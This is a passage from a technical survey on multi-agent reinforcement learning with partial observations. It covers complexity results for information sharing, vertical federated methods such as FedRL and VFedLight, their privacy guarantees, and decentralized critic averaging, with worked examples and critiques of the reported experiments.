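| Anything, even everything | May be uninformative | Approximate equilibrium | PSPACE-hard |
| Nothing | γ-observable, even with γ = 1 | Approximate equilibrium | PSPACE-hard |
| Any of the patterns above | γ-observable | Approximate equilibrium | Quasi-polynomial time |
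| Everything, one step late | γ-observable, even with γ = 1 | Best policy for a team | NP-hard |

An approximate equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy. For teams and two-player zero-sum games, the algorithms find a Nash equilibrium. For other games they find a correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through shared random signals. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

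Both PSPACE-hardness results concern the worst case. To show that sharing is not enough, Liu and Zhang start from an arbitrary single-agent POMDP and add a second agent with one available action and one possible observation. The second agent has nothing useful to share, so the original agent still faces the original POMDP. Finding even an approximately optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard.

To show that informative observations are not enough, they let the added agent see the state perfectly but still give it only one action and no way to communicate. The joint observations now determine the state, so γ = 1, but the agent whose actions matter still faces the same POMDP. The two-bit game is a special case of this construction.

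Even with both conditions, a planner can't afford to consider every history. Let O be the number of possible joint observations and A the number of joint actions. If every agent remembers all it has seen and done, then at step h there are at least

(OA)ʰ⁻¹

combinations of common and private information, because each joint history corresponds to a different combination. Sharing moves entries from the private part to the common part without reducing the total. The tiger problem has 4 joint observations and 9 joint actions, so the bound at step 10 is 36⁹, or about 10¹⁴. Planners for the tiger problem can merge most of these histories, but in general they have no such shortcut.

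### Why a short memory is enough

Liu and Zhang's solution is to discard all but the last L steps of the common information. The coordinator assumes every state was equally likely L steps ago, then updates that belief using the observations and actions since. If the observations are informative, the error from this assumption soon becomes negligible.

Suppose two agents in the tiger problem pool their readings, and the first two both indicate that the tiger is on the left. The correct belief that it is on the left is then 0.97, while a coordinator that has forgotten these readings has a belief of 0.5. After one more round of listening, the gap falls from 0.47 to an expected 0.16. If both new readings also indicate the left, the correct belief becomes 0.999 and the coordinator's becomes 0.97.

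Using a theorem that Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved for single agents, Liu and Zhang show that the expected error in the belief is at most ε if

L ≥ C · γ⁻⁴ · log(S / ε)

where S is the number of states and C is a constant. The memory has to grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. This matters because belief errors accumulate. In an episode of K steps, errors of size ε can leave the final policy up to about K²ε from equilibrium, so the planner needs very accurate beliefs.

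At most (AO)ᴸ truncated histories are possible, and the planner can work backwards from the last step, finding an equilibrium in prescriptions for each of them. This is where the sharing pattern is needed. It keeps the private part small, so that the planner has to truncate only the common part. With one-step delayed sharing, full sharing or one-directional sharing, the total time grows as

(AO) to the power C · γ⁻⁴ · log(SK / ε)

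The guarantee also requires that the coordinator's belief not depend on the strategies the agents used earlier. This would fail if the tiger agents shared their actions but not their readings. The coordinator would learn nothing from seeing agent 2 listen if agent 2's policy was to listen whatever it heard, but would learn that it heard the tiger on the right if its policy was to open a door after hearing the tiger on the left. A planner that works backwards has not yet chosen the earlier policies, so it could not compute the belief. Liu and Zhang prove that all their sharing patterns avoid this problem.

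The constants make the theorem much less useful in practice than its growth rate suggests. The proof guarantees only that a measure of the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ at each step. With γ = 0.7, the memory length it guarantees to be sufficient is more than four trillion steps. Beliefs in the tiger problem converge far faster, so a short memory may work well even though the theorem doesn't explain why. The numbers A and O count joint actions and joint observations, so they grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Liu and Zhang leave this growth as an open problem.

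### Learning without a model

The planner above knows the probabilities of transitions, observations and rewards, but a learning algorithm has to estimate them from experience. Estimating them separately for every prescription would be too slow, because the number of prescriptions is exponential in the amount of private information. Liu and Zhang's algorithm instead estimates two simpler quantities. One is how likely each piece of private information is, given the truncated common information. The other is how likely each next observation is, given the truncated common information, the private information and the actions. Together with a prescription, which determines the actions, these give the probability of what happens next.

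The algorithm explores with several sets of policies, builds a model from each, plans in every model, and then tests the resulting policies in the real environment. With high probability, it finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, using a quasi-polynomial number of episodes.

Earlier work had achieved sample efficiency without computational efficiency. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, introduced "weakly revealing" problems for single agents, a class that excludes cases where observations are too uninformative to learn from. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the idea to several agents, each of which sees only its own observations and actions. They proved that a polynomial number of samples is enough to find approximate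 equilibria if there are few agents. Their algorithm considers the models that fit the data well and plans with the most favourable one. Liu and Zhang note that no efficient method is known for the computations this step requires. Informative observations can thus limit how much experience agents need even if they don't share, while the PSPACE-hardness result concerns the computation that remains.

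### Finding the best policy for a team

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for a team. One example is the plan to listen twice in the variant of the tiger problem with no penalty for jointly opening the right-hand door.

Finding the best joint policy is harder. Liu and Zhang show that it is NP-hard for two agents with one-step delayed sharing, even if γ = 1. Their proof uses one-step problems in which each agent sees half of the state and must act before any message arrives, so the agents effectively cannot communicate. Tsitsiklis and Athans had proved in 1985 that this "team decision problem" is NP-hard.

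The obstacle is choosing the prescriptions. If one agent's prescription is fixed, the team's expected reward is a linear function of the other's, which is easy to maximize. Maximizing over both at once is harder because the best prescription for each agent depends on the other's. With ten possible private observations and three actions, each agent has 59,049 deterministic prescriptions, so a coordinator that compared all pairs would have to examine about 3.5 billion at a single step.

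Liu and Zhang identify three kinds of structure that remove this obstacle:

- Only one agent affects the state at each step, the others' actions stay private, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action. The coordinator can then choose each prescription separately.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the agents below it in a hierarchy know. The coordinator can then work through the agents in order.
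- The state, observations and rewards split into separate parts, one for each agent. The coordinator can then solve a separate problem for each agent, and the time no longer grows exponentially with their number.

Full and one-directional sharing satisfy the nesting condition, so γ-observability alone is enough to plan for the best team policy in quasi-polynomial time. One-step delayed sharing doesn't satisfy it, because neither agent has seen the other's newest observation. For this pattern, Liu and Zhang assume that the problem splits into separate parts.

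That assumption removes most of the reason to pool observations. If the agents' parts of the state also start out independent, no agent's observations are relevant to another's decision, and each can do as well without pooling. The tiger problem doesn't fit this case, because both agents face the same tiger and are rewarded for acting together. For teams that need each other's observations but receive them a step late, this theory provides an efficient way to find an equilibrium, but no efficient way to find the best policy.

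### Experiments

Liu and Zhang first tested whether sharing helps standard learning algorithms. They used three simulated tasks in which simple agents move and communicate, and varied the delay in sharing observations from zero to infinity (no sharing). They trained agents with MAPPO, which uses central training, and with IPPO, which trains each agent separately. Shorter delays led to faster learning, higher final rewards and less variation between training runs in every case except MAPPO on the Spread task.

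They then tested their own algorithm on the tiger and box-pushing problems against two earlier methods based on common information, FM-E and RNN-E. These are the results for the tiger problem, next to the best values possible with full, immediate sharing:

| Steps | Liu and Zhang | FM-E | RNN-E | Optimum with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.06 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 20.89 | −4.76 | −7.00 | 22.7 |
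| 5 | 27.95 | −6.37 | −10.04 | 26.8 |
| 6 | 36.03 | −7.99 | −11.90 | 35.1 |
| 7 | 37.72 | −7.99 | −13.92 | 40.2 |

Liu and Zhang don't specify which sharing pattern they used here. Their score for three steps is far above 8.8, the maximum possible with a one-step delay, which suggests full sharing. Some scores are slightly above the optimum, as can happen with averages over a limited number of episodes.

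The comparison shows that their algorithm can find nearly optimal policies, but the two rival methods are easy to beat. RNN-E scores about as badly throughout as agents that always listen, who would get −6 over three steps and −14 over seven. Both rivals earn less than the best agents that never communicate, who get 5.2 over three steps and 10.4 over six.

The methods' scores are closer in the box-pushing problem. Over seven steps, Liu and Zhang's algorithm scores 145.35, FM-E 138.44 and RNN-E 132.70. Over three steps, FM-E scores 64.22 and Liu and Zhang's algorithm 62.78, so their statement that their methods "consistently outperform the baselines" is slightly too strong.

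### Extensions in 2026

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and studies agents that learn what to share as well as how to act. The "quasi-classical" condition is that if agent 1's action affects what agent 2 observes, agent 2 also knows whatever agent 1 knew when it acted. The paper gives planning and learning algorithms with guarantees for such teams, including some whose common beliefs depend on past strategies. It also shows that without its structural assumptions, the problem can become computationally hard even though agents can choose their messages.

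Two other papers apply the division into common and private information to games. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies truncation in games with no fixed end. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) considers games in which a single function captures every agent's incentive to change its policy. Each agent acts on its current observation, an internal memory and the common information.

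### When more information makes everyone worse off

A team can always agree to ignore extra information, but agents with conflicting interests may not be able to. An algorithm that finds an equilibrium under each sharing pattern may therefore find a worse one when the agents share more.

Suppose two agents each see one fair bit, as in the two-bit game, and the exclusive-or of the bits determines which agent is lucky. Without knowing each other's bit, they simultaneously accept or reject a deal. If both accept, each receives 6. Otherwise, the lucky agent receives 10 and the other receives nothing.

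Neither agent can tell from its own bit who is lucky, so each expects 5 without the deal and 6 with it, and accepting is an equilibrium. If they pool their bits before deciding, both know who is lucky, and the lucky one rejects the deal because 10 is more than 6. Each agent is lucky half the time, so its average reward falls from 6 to 5. Both are worse off even though the pooled observations determine the state and arrive on time, and both agents use them correctly. A team maximizing its total reward would accept the deal with or without the bits and earn 12 instead of 10.

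The deal also fails if only agent 1 learns both bits and agent 2 knows this. Agent 1 would accept only when agent 2 was lucky. Agent 2's answer would then matter only when agent 2 preferred to reject, so it would reject. Agent 1 would average 5 despite knowing more than its partner, and would do better if it could prove that it had never received agent 2's bit.

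## Federated agents that exchange value estimates

In the methods described so far, agents share raw observations. Hospitals, households and competing companies often can't or won't do that, but they may agree to exchange something they compute from their data, such as estimates of how much reward each action would bring. Vertical federated reinforcement learning relies on such exchanges.

### Dividing the state among the agents

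The definition of the vertical setting by Qi and colleagues builds in the assumption that the agents' observations together make up the state. In their notation,

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_N = S

where Oᵢ is the observation space of agent i and S is the global state space. Even their microgrid example may not satisfy this condition, because no agent in it observes the clouds moving towards the solar panels, although they affect how much power the panels will generate next.

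*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption by writing the state as a list of the agents' parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* gives a more cautious definition, in which participants observe different subsets of the global state, or different kinds of data about it, and these observations need not add up to the whole state.

### How FedRL works

According to Qi and colleagues, FedRL was the first implementation of the vertical approach. Zhuo, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for two agents, α and β, that observe different features and may not exchange them. Only α sees rewards, so β could not learn a policy from its own data.

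Each agent has a Q-network, a neural network that takes an observation and outputs one number for each action. In ordinary Q-learning, this number is a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. FedRL trains the agents as follows:

1. Each agent runs its own Q-network on its observation, adds random Gaussian noise to the outputs, and sends them to the other agent.
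2. A shared network takes both sets of numbers as input and computes a combined value estimate.
3. Agent α computes a training target, which is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and sends it to β. (The printed formula evaluates that action at the current observation, presumably by mistake.)
4. Each agent in turn adjusts its own Q-network and the shared network to bring the combined estimate closer to the target. It treats the other agent's numbers as constants, and then passes on the updated shared network.

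The agents also need common record numbers, so that when α trains on a stored step, β can find its own observation from the same step. If the agents are two hospitals, a number might refer to a patient both have treated. Each hospital then learns which of its patients the other has seen just by agreeing on these numbers.

During execution, the agents still send each other their new outputs at every step before acting, because the shared network takes both sets as input. FedRL is therefore a form of communication, and information from β can reach α before α acts. The trained policy also depends on a working connection, and Zhuo and colleagues don't test it with late or lost messages.

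FedRL can in principle solve the two-bit game, with agent 1 as α and agent 2 as β, even though accurate value estimates are useless there. Training adjusts β's outputs to make the combined estimate more accurate, even if the outputs themselves are not accurate values. β can therefore learn to use its "Q-values" as a message, sending one pair of numbers when its bit is 0 and another when it is 1. The shared network can then compute the exclusive-or.

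This creates a problem if β also has to act. In the printed algorithm, β chooses the action with the largest output from its own Q-network during training, even though nothing ensures that those outputs rank its actions correctly. In the description of testing, both agents instead use the combined estimates.

*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* incorrectly describes FedRL as an average of the agents' value functions, weighted in proportion to how much data each agent has. FedRL uses a shared network that is not limited to averaging.

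### Two agents meeting in a grid

The main experiment places two agents at random on a grid with obstacles, where they have to find each other. Agent α sees the 3×3 block of cells around it and β sees a 5×5 block. Each can move in four directions. The reward is −10 for hitting an obstacle, +50 for meeting and −1 for any other step, plus a bonus that grows as the agents get closer. Zhuo and colleagues generated 8,000 maps for each of three grid sizes and used 6,400 for training, 800 for validation and 800 for testing. An episode fails if the agents don't meet within a time limit, which is 178 steps on the largest grid.

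They compared two variants of FedRL with a Q-network trained only on α's data and one trained on both agents' raw data. The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Success, 8×8 | Success, 16×16 | Success, 32×32 | Reward, 8×8 | Reward, 16×16 | Reward, 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α's data alone | 88.3% | 76.2% | 71.4% | 13.8 | −112.1 | −285.9 |
| FedRL-1 | 92.5% | 79.8% | 77.9% | 18.2 | −94.2 | −226.6 |
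| FedRL-2 | 95.1% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 19.1 | −84.1 | −189.8 |
| Raw data pooled | 93.7% | 83.4% | 79.7% | 31.3 | −38.1 | −52.7 |

FedRL-2 has a slightly higher success rate than the network with pooled raw data, but it closes only 41% of the reward gap between α alone and pooled data on the largest grid, 38% on the middle one and 30% on the smallest. The success rate measures only whether the agents meet in time, while the reward also reflects how long they take and how often they hit obstacles. On the largest grid, FedRL-2's reward per episode is 137 points lower than that of the network with pooled data, equivalent to about 14 extra collisions. Its agents presumably take much worse routes.

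Zhuo and colleagues suggest that FedRL-2 has the higher success rate because its three-part network suits the task better than a single network. If so, the structure could also account for some of FedRL's advantage over α alone. A version of FedRL with β's messages blanked out would have separated the effect of the structure from that of the messages, but they don't report one. They also don't specify how β moves when only α's data is used for training, so part of the gain might come from having a more competent partner.

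Even the pooled views are far from the full state. The two blocks contain at most 34 cells, or about 3% of the largest grid. As the paper describes them, they record obstacles but not the agents' coordinates or the direction of the partner. An agent that saw the whole map could therefore outperform the baseline with pooled raw data.

Past observations supply some of the information missing from the current views. Zhuo and colleagues gave the networks between 2 and 32 past observations, and success rates rose with the length of the history. The gains levelled off after about 16 observations on the two smaller grids but had not levelled off by 32 on the largest. On the larger grids, the network with pooled raw data did no better than α alone when histories were very short, so a second view was of little use there without a longer history.

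The paper contradicts itself about how FedRL-1 and FedRL-2 differ. It first states that FedRL-1 adds noise to the outputs at test time and FedRL-2 does not, but two later passages state the opposite. If the first description is correct, noise lowers success on the largest grid from 82.0% to 77.9%, and the better result comes without any protection at execution. If the later passages are correct, noise improves performance. That would be surprising because noise can't add information to a message, though a network trained on noisy inputs might work less well on clean ones.

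### Extracting instructions from text

The second experiment comes closer to satisfying the assumption that the agents' observations add up to the state. The task is to pick out the words that describe actions in a set of instructions, such as "cook" and "rice" in a recipe. For each word, α sees the part of speech, and β sees a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning. Only α sees the rewards. The score, F1, combines the fraction of selected words that are correct with the fraction of correct words selected:

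| Method | Windows help | Cooking | Home and garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| α's data alone | 92.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| FedRL-1 | 93.8% | 85.1% | 75.6% |
| FedRL-2 | 94.4% | 84.9% | 75.9% |
| Raw data pooled | 94.6% | 83.4% | 74.6% |

FedRL gains about ten points on the two harder datasets and matches or exceeds pooled data there. This is the stronger evidence that exchanged outputs can replace raw observations, but the task avoids most of what makes partial observability difficult. The agents' choices don't alter the text, and the agents can match their records by word position. The comparison also lacks a baseline that combines α's rewards with β's features alone. Embeddings often indicate a word's part of speech, so β's features might have been nearly enough without α's.

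### What action values reveal about an observation

Honest value estimates contain no useful information in the two-bit game, but in the tiger problem they can contain all of it. Suppose each tiger agent has listened once and computes the expected reward of three joint choices from its own reading:

| What the agent heard | Both open left | Both open right | Both listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | −39.5 | 9.5 | −2 |
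| Tiger on the right | 9.5 | −39.5 | −2 |

Either row reveals the reading. The agents don't need a neural network to combine the two rows, because a simple average leads to the best decision. If both heard the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door has the highest average value. If they heard different things, the averages are −15 for opening either door and −2 for listening, so they listen. Exchanging values therefore earns the same 10.8 points over two steps as exchanging readings.

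A tiger reading on its own changes the expected reward of an action, whereas a bit in the exclusive-or game matters only in combination with the other bit. An honest value estimate averages over everything the sender does not know, including the recipient's private information. So two observations with the same average values produce the same message, even if the recipient needs to respond to them differently.

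Training the outputs as messages can remove this limitation, but the size of the message still matters. In the grid world, β's 5×5 view can show up to 2²⁴ patterns of obstacles, since β's own cell is always free. Describing one takes at most 24 bits, and β sends four numbers. With unlimited precision, a single number could identify the pattern. With noise, information theory limits each number to

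½ · log₂(1 + P / σ²) bits

on average, where P is the variance of the outputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. FedRL uses σ = 1. If the outputs also have a variance of 1, four numbers can convey at most 2 bits. To convey 24 bits, their standard deviation would have to be at least about 64. An agent may need only a few of those bits to choose well, but it has to learn which ones.

### What the noise removes

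FedRL's noise is meant to provide differential privacy, which limits how much a published output reveals about the private input behind it. In Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, the standard condition for Gaussian noise is

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) · Δ / ε

Here Δ is the largest change in the outputs when one private input replaces a similar one. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The condition applies when ε is below 1.

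FedRL fixes σ at 1 but sets no limit on Δ. With δ = 0.00001 and ε just under 1, σ = 1 meets the condition only if the outputs change by no more than about 0.2. Rewards in the grid world range from −10 for a collision to at least 50 for a meeting. If the outputs varied as widely as the rewards, the condition would require noise with a standard deviation of about 290, which would obscure most of the useful information. Zhuo and colleagues report neither ε nor δ, so their experiments don't establish a particular level of privacy.

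Training can also reduce the effect of the noise. Suppose β sends the numbers (0, 1) if its bit is 0 and (1, 0) if it is 1. With σ = 1, α can recover the bit 76% of the time. If β's network learns to send (0, 10) and (10, 0) instead, α misreads fewer than one message in a trillion. FedRL's training objective favours the larger numbers because they make the combined estimate more accurate.

Repetition weakens the protection further. If β sends the same outputs 100 times with fresh noise, α can average the messages and reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. Wang and Hegde avoid this in the related problem of hiding the reward function. They add a random function to the value estimates, so repeated queries about the same state return the same noise. Their guarantee still requires the noise to grow with the square root of the number of training updates.

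### Radio networks, recommendations and traffic lights

Later systems keep FedRL's basic design but use it for different purposes. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in O-RAN Slicing* (Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci, 2022) applies it to two programs that manage a mobile network. One sets the transmission power of the base stations, and the other divides radio capacity among groups of users. A shared network takes both programs' Q-values and returns adjusted ones. At the highest traffic load, the method reduced delay for time-critical traffic by 33% and increased throughput for broadband users by 11%, compared with programs that learned independently. Its final reward was slightly lower than that of a single controller that made both decisions.

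Missing observations can't explain much of this gain. Both programs already observe the queues and delays. The power controller also observes the current transmission power, which is the only information that pooling adds for the other program. The improvement probably comes from coordinating the two actions, much as a common signal accounts for most of the gain from sharing in the two-step tiger problem. *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Uplink Centric Broadband Communication Optimization over Unlicensed Spectrum* applies vertical federation to a mobile network and a WiFi network that use the same frequencies but may be unable to share raw data.

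*FedSlate* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) recommends content to a user of two platforms, and assumes that what the user sees on one platform affects how they respond on the other. Only platform A records the user's engagement, which serves as the reward. Each platform computes a value for every candidate item and sends the values to a central server without adding noise. The server's network returns adjusted values, which the platforms use to choose a list of recommendations. As in FedRL, platform B learns from targets based on A's rewards.

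Deng and colleagues tested FedSlate in a simulation where some content is engaging but lowers the user's satisfaction over time. With 100 candidate items, platform A's best reward was 1,106.6, compared with 1,115.1 for SlateQ, an existing method that uses one platform's data. With 500 items, the figures were 1,107.1 and 1,118.0. FedSlate needed 31% and 16% fewer training episodes to reach its best reward, but there is no sign that information from B improved A's final decisions. SlateQ ran in a simpler simulation with only one platform, so the comparison is approximate. (A later table also gives FedSlate's reward with 100 items as 1,115.1, the figure that the main comparison gives for SlateQ.)

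Platform B benefited much more. Its best reward was 17% to 20% above the average for random recommendations, the only baseline available to a platform that has no feedback. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim that federation helps agents without rewards the most, but B mainly gained a training signal rather than a view of the missing state. The value of that signal depends on how closely the platforms are related. When Deng and colleagues weakened the link between them, B's best reward fell from 1,102.3 to 1,042.9. In a version that gave B its own rewards, its best reward was 1,108.9.

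Deng and colleagues also checked whether the server uses both platforms' values. They replaced its network with a linear one, and performance on platform B fell almost to the level of random recommendations. They take this as evidence that the federation works. But the linear network still had both sets of values and lost only the ability to represent nonlinear functions. Blanking out one platform's values would have been a more direct test.

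In VFedLight, agents exchange encoded data and gradients instead of value estimates. *Collaborating Without Compromising Privacy* (Wang, Tan and Yang, 2024) uses it to control the traffic lights at a single intersection. The city counts vehicles with sensors in the road, while companies such as ride-hailing services know how many of their own vehicles are in each lane and how long these have been delayed. Each company's network converts its data into a short list of numbers, which the city's network combines with its own data to decide whether to change the lights. During training, the city sends back gradients, which show how each company should change its numbers to improve the decision.

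In a simulated morning rush hour, average delays in seconds were:

| Base demand in vehicles per hour (north–south, east–west) | Conventional control | VFedLight | Learning from pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 550 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| 300, 600 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| 350, 650 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 21.2 |

VFedLight achieves between 56% and 71% of the reduction in delay that pooled data provides. Wang and colleagues don't test a learning system that uses only the city's sensors, so it is unclear how much of VFedLight's improvement comes from the companies' data. The conventional controller doesn't learn, so learning alone might account for a large part of the improvement.

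They also define the state as the combined observations of the city and the companies. But the reward depends on the delay of every vehicle, and the companies know only the delays of their own vehicles. The pooled observations therefore don't determine the reward.

Work from 2025 and 2026 continues the shift from values towards learned features. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes combining the agents' Q-values from combining feature vectors, and calls the latter more sophisticated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* says that agents may exchange model parameters, embeddings, intermediate representations and gradients. It also warns that standard analyses of federated learning don't account for how the data in reinforcement learning changes as the agents' policies change.

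Agents can exchange values without combining their partial views. *FedQHD* (2026) aggregates Q-values from agents whose networks represent observations differently, so averaging their parameters directly would not make sense. It performed at least as well as other federated Q-learning methods on four control tasks. But this is horizontal federation, so the Q-values don't give an agent information from other agents about the current state of its own environment.

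### The privacy cost of useful outputs

Wang and colleagues argue that VFedLight is private because outsiders see only short outputs and gradients, and they cite an earlier proof that these are not enough to recover the data. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, however, warns that exchanging intermediate representations and gradients can expose sensitive information, and notes that practical systems typically add further protection.

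Experiments with other systems have demonstrated this risk. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructs recognizable images of the rooms a robot had seen from Q-learning gradients. The attack also identified the robot's action correctly in all 240 samples. It would not apply directly to VFedLight, which sends gradients with respect to its messages, not its network parameters. Finished policies can also leak information. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) reports recovering the map of a grid world from a policy trained in it.

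Encryption offers stronger protection than noise. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright, 2008) studied agents with different observations of one environment eleven years before FedRL, and treated the Q-values themselves as private. The agents keep an encrypted table of values for every combination of observations and actions. They can update the table without decrypting it, and a secure protocol reveals to each agent only which action to take.

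In their test, two factories decide whether to pass jobs to each other, and each sees only its own backlog:

| Method | Average reward | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Each factory learns from its own data and reward | 84.2 | 5.8 seconds |
| The factories share rewards but not observations | 87.4 | 5.2 seconds |
| The factories pool all data | 90.0 | 5.1 seconds |
| The factories use encryption | 90.0 | About 10 days |

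The encrypted method matches pooled data exactly, but takes about 170,000 times as long on the 2008 hardware. Sharing rewards alone provides more than half of the gain. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, describes a similar trade-off in which encryption is reliable but computationally demanding, while differential privacy is efficient but unsafe in some cases.

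Even perfect encryption can't hide information that an agent's own action reveals. Sakuma and colleagues therefore exclude from their guarantee anything an agent can infer from its own data and the actions it learns to take. In the two-bit game, if agent 1 answers correctly 90% of the time, it can use its own bit and its answer to guess agent 2's bit with 90% accuracy, whatever protocol produced the answer. Likewise, an agent in the tiger problem that hears the tiger on the left and is then told to keep listening can infer that its partner heard it on the right.

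Agents can protect details that don't affect anyone else's decision. For instance, a power company that needs only the total demand on a microgrid could receive an encrypted sum without learning what each household uses.

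## Averaging model parameters when rewards or observations are private

FedRL's agents must exchange messages at every step, even after training. In other methods, agents communicate only during training, when they periodically average the parameters of their models. Each agent then acts alone. Researchers use averaging both for agents with different rewards and for agents with different observations. It can recover the missing information when rewards differ, but generally not when observations differ.

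### Private rewards

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, consider N agents in one environment. Every agent sees the full state s and the joint action a, but only its own reward rᵢ. Their shared objective is to maximize the long-run average of r̄, the mean of their N rewards. There is no central controller, and each agent can send messages only to its neighbours in a communication network whose links may change over time.

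Each agent has its own policy and its own critic Q(s, a; ωᵢ), where ωᵢ are the critic's parameters. The critic estimates how far future rewards will exceed or fall short of their long-run average after joint action a in state s. At each step, agent i updates a running average μᵢ of its own rewards and adjusts its critic:

δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ)

ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β · δᵢ · ∇Q(s, a; ωᵢ)

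The error δᵢ is positive if the reward and the value of the next step were together better than the critic had estimated. The gradient ∇Q indicates how to change the parameters to raise the estimate, and β sets the size of the change. Up to this point, agent i has used no reward but its own. It then sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and replaces its parameters with a weighted average:

ωᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · ω̃ⱼ

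The weights cᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each agent i, and are zero for agents not linked to it. Each agent improves its own policy, without averaging it with the others', by comparing the critic's value for the action it took with the values of its other actions, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

### Three agents with rewards of 3, 1 and −1

Suppose one joint action gives three agents rewards of 3, 1 and −1, and every other joint action gives them all 0. If the third agent considered only its own reward, it would avoid this action, even though the team's average reward would be 1.

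To keep the arithmetic short, let each episode last one step. The critic then only has to estimate the immediate reward qᵢ of this joint action, and its local update is qᵢ ← qᵢ + β(rᵢ − qᵢ). All estimates start at 0, and β = 0.1. The agents form a line, in which agent 2 has links to both of the others. One choice of weights that Zhang and colleagues suggest is known as Metropolis weights:

cᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

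Here dᵢ is the number of agent i's neighbours. Each link in the line gets a weight of 1/3. The agents at the ends give the remaining 2/3 to their own estimates, and agent 2 gives the remaining 1/3 to its own.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First local update | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| First averaging | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Second local update | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
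| Second averaging | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| After many rounds | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Averaging brings the estimates closer together without changing their mean. The local updates change the mean by 0.1 × (1 − q̄), as if a single learner had received the average reward of 1. The mean therefore converges to 1, even though no agent observes the average reward and agents 1 and 3 never communicate directly.

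With a constant β, the individual estimates don't fully agree, because each local update pulls agent 1 up and agent 3 down again. In this example, agents 1 and 3 end up 4β / (1 + 2β) away from the mean. This gap shrinks to zero as β does, so the algorithm decreases β over time. All three agents then value the joint action at 1, and agent 3 has a reason to take part.

The general proof has the same two parts. First, if the critic is linear in its parameters, the mean of the agents' errors δᵢ depends only on the means of the rewards, the μᵢ and the parameters. The mean parameters therefore follow the same path on average as those of a single critic that receives the mean reward r̄. Second, averaging removes disagreement between the agents' parameters faster than the shrinking local updates create it.

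This works because all the critics take the same input, (s, a), and the missing quantity is an average. An agent with no rewards, like the one in FedRL, could take part by using 0 as its reward at every step. That would scale down the average reward without changing which joint policies are best.

### Conditions and experiments

Zhang and colleagues prove that all the critics converge to the parameters that a standard learner would find if it saw the average reward. The proof assumes that:

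- rewards are bounded, every policy gives every action some probability, and the agents can reach every state from every other without getting stuck in a fixed cycle;
- the critic is a weighted sum of linearly independent features, which can't add up to a constant;
- the policies change more slowly than the critics, so that the critics can keep up;
- the network is connected on average, though not necessarily at every moment, and link failures don't depend on the latest rewards;
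- the weights give every agent the same total influence on average.

The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose agent 1, which earns 3, is in the middle of the line, and each agent takes a simple average of its own estimate and its neighbours'. With small steps, the estimates settle near 9/7 instead of 1, because agent 1's estimate enters three averages and each of the other agents' estimates enters only two. Metropolis weights prevent this bias.

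The policies also converge, but only to a point near a local optimum, and only if the critic's features can closely represent the true values. Recovering the average reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents find the best joint policy.

A second version of the algorithm learns the average reward function explicitly. Its critic estimates only the values of states, not of actions, so an agent that judged its actions by its own reward would improve its policy for itself rather than for the team. Each agent instead fits a model of the reward to its own data and averages the model's parameters with its neighbours'. The model with the smallest total squared error across all agents also fits their average reward best. In the example, (x − 3)² + (x − 1)² + (x + 1)² is smallest at x = 1, which is the average of 3, 1 and −1.

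Zhang and colleagues argue that both versions keep individual reward functions private, since the agents send only parameters. These parameters can reveal rewards, though. In the table, agent 2's first message is 0.10. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 started at 0 with β = 0.1, it can work out that agent 2's reward was 1. With only two agents, each can also work out the other's reward from the average and its own reward.

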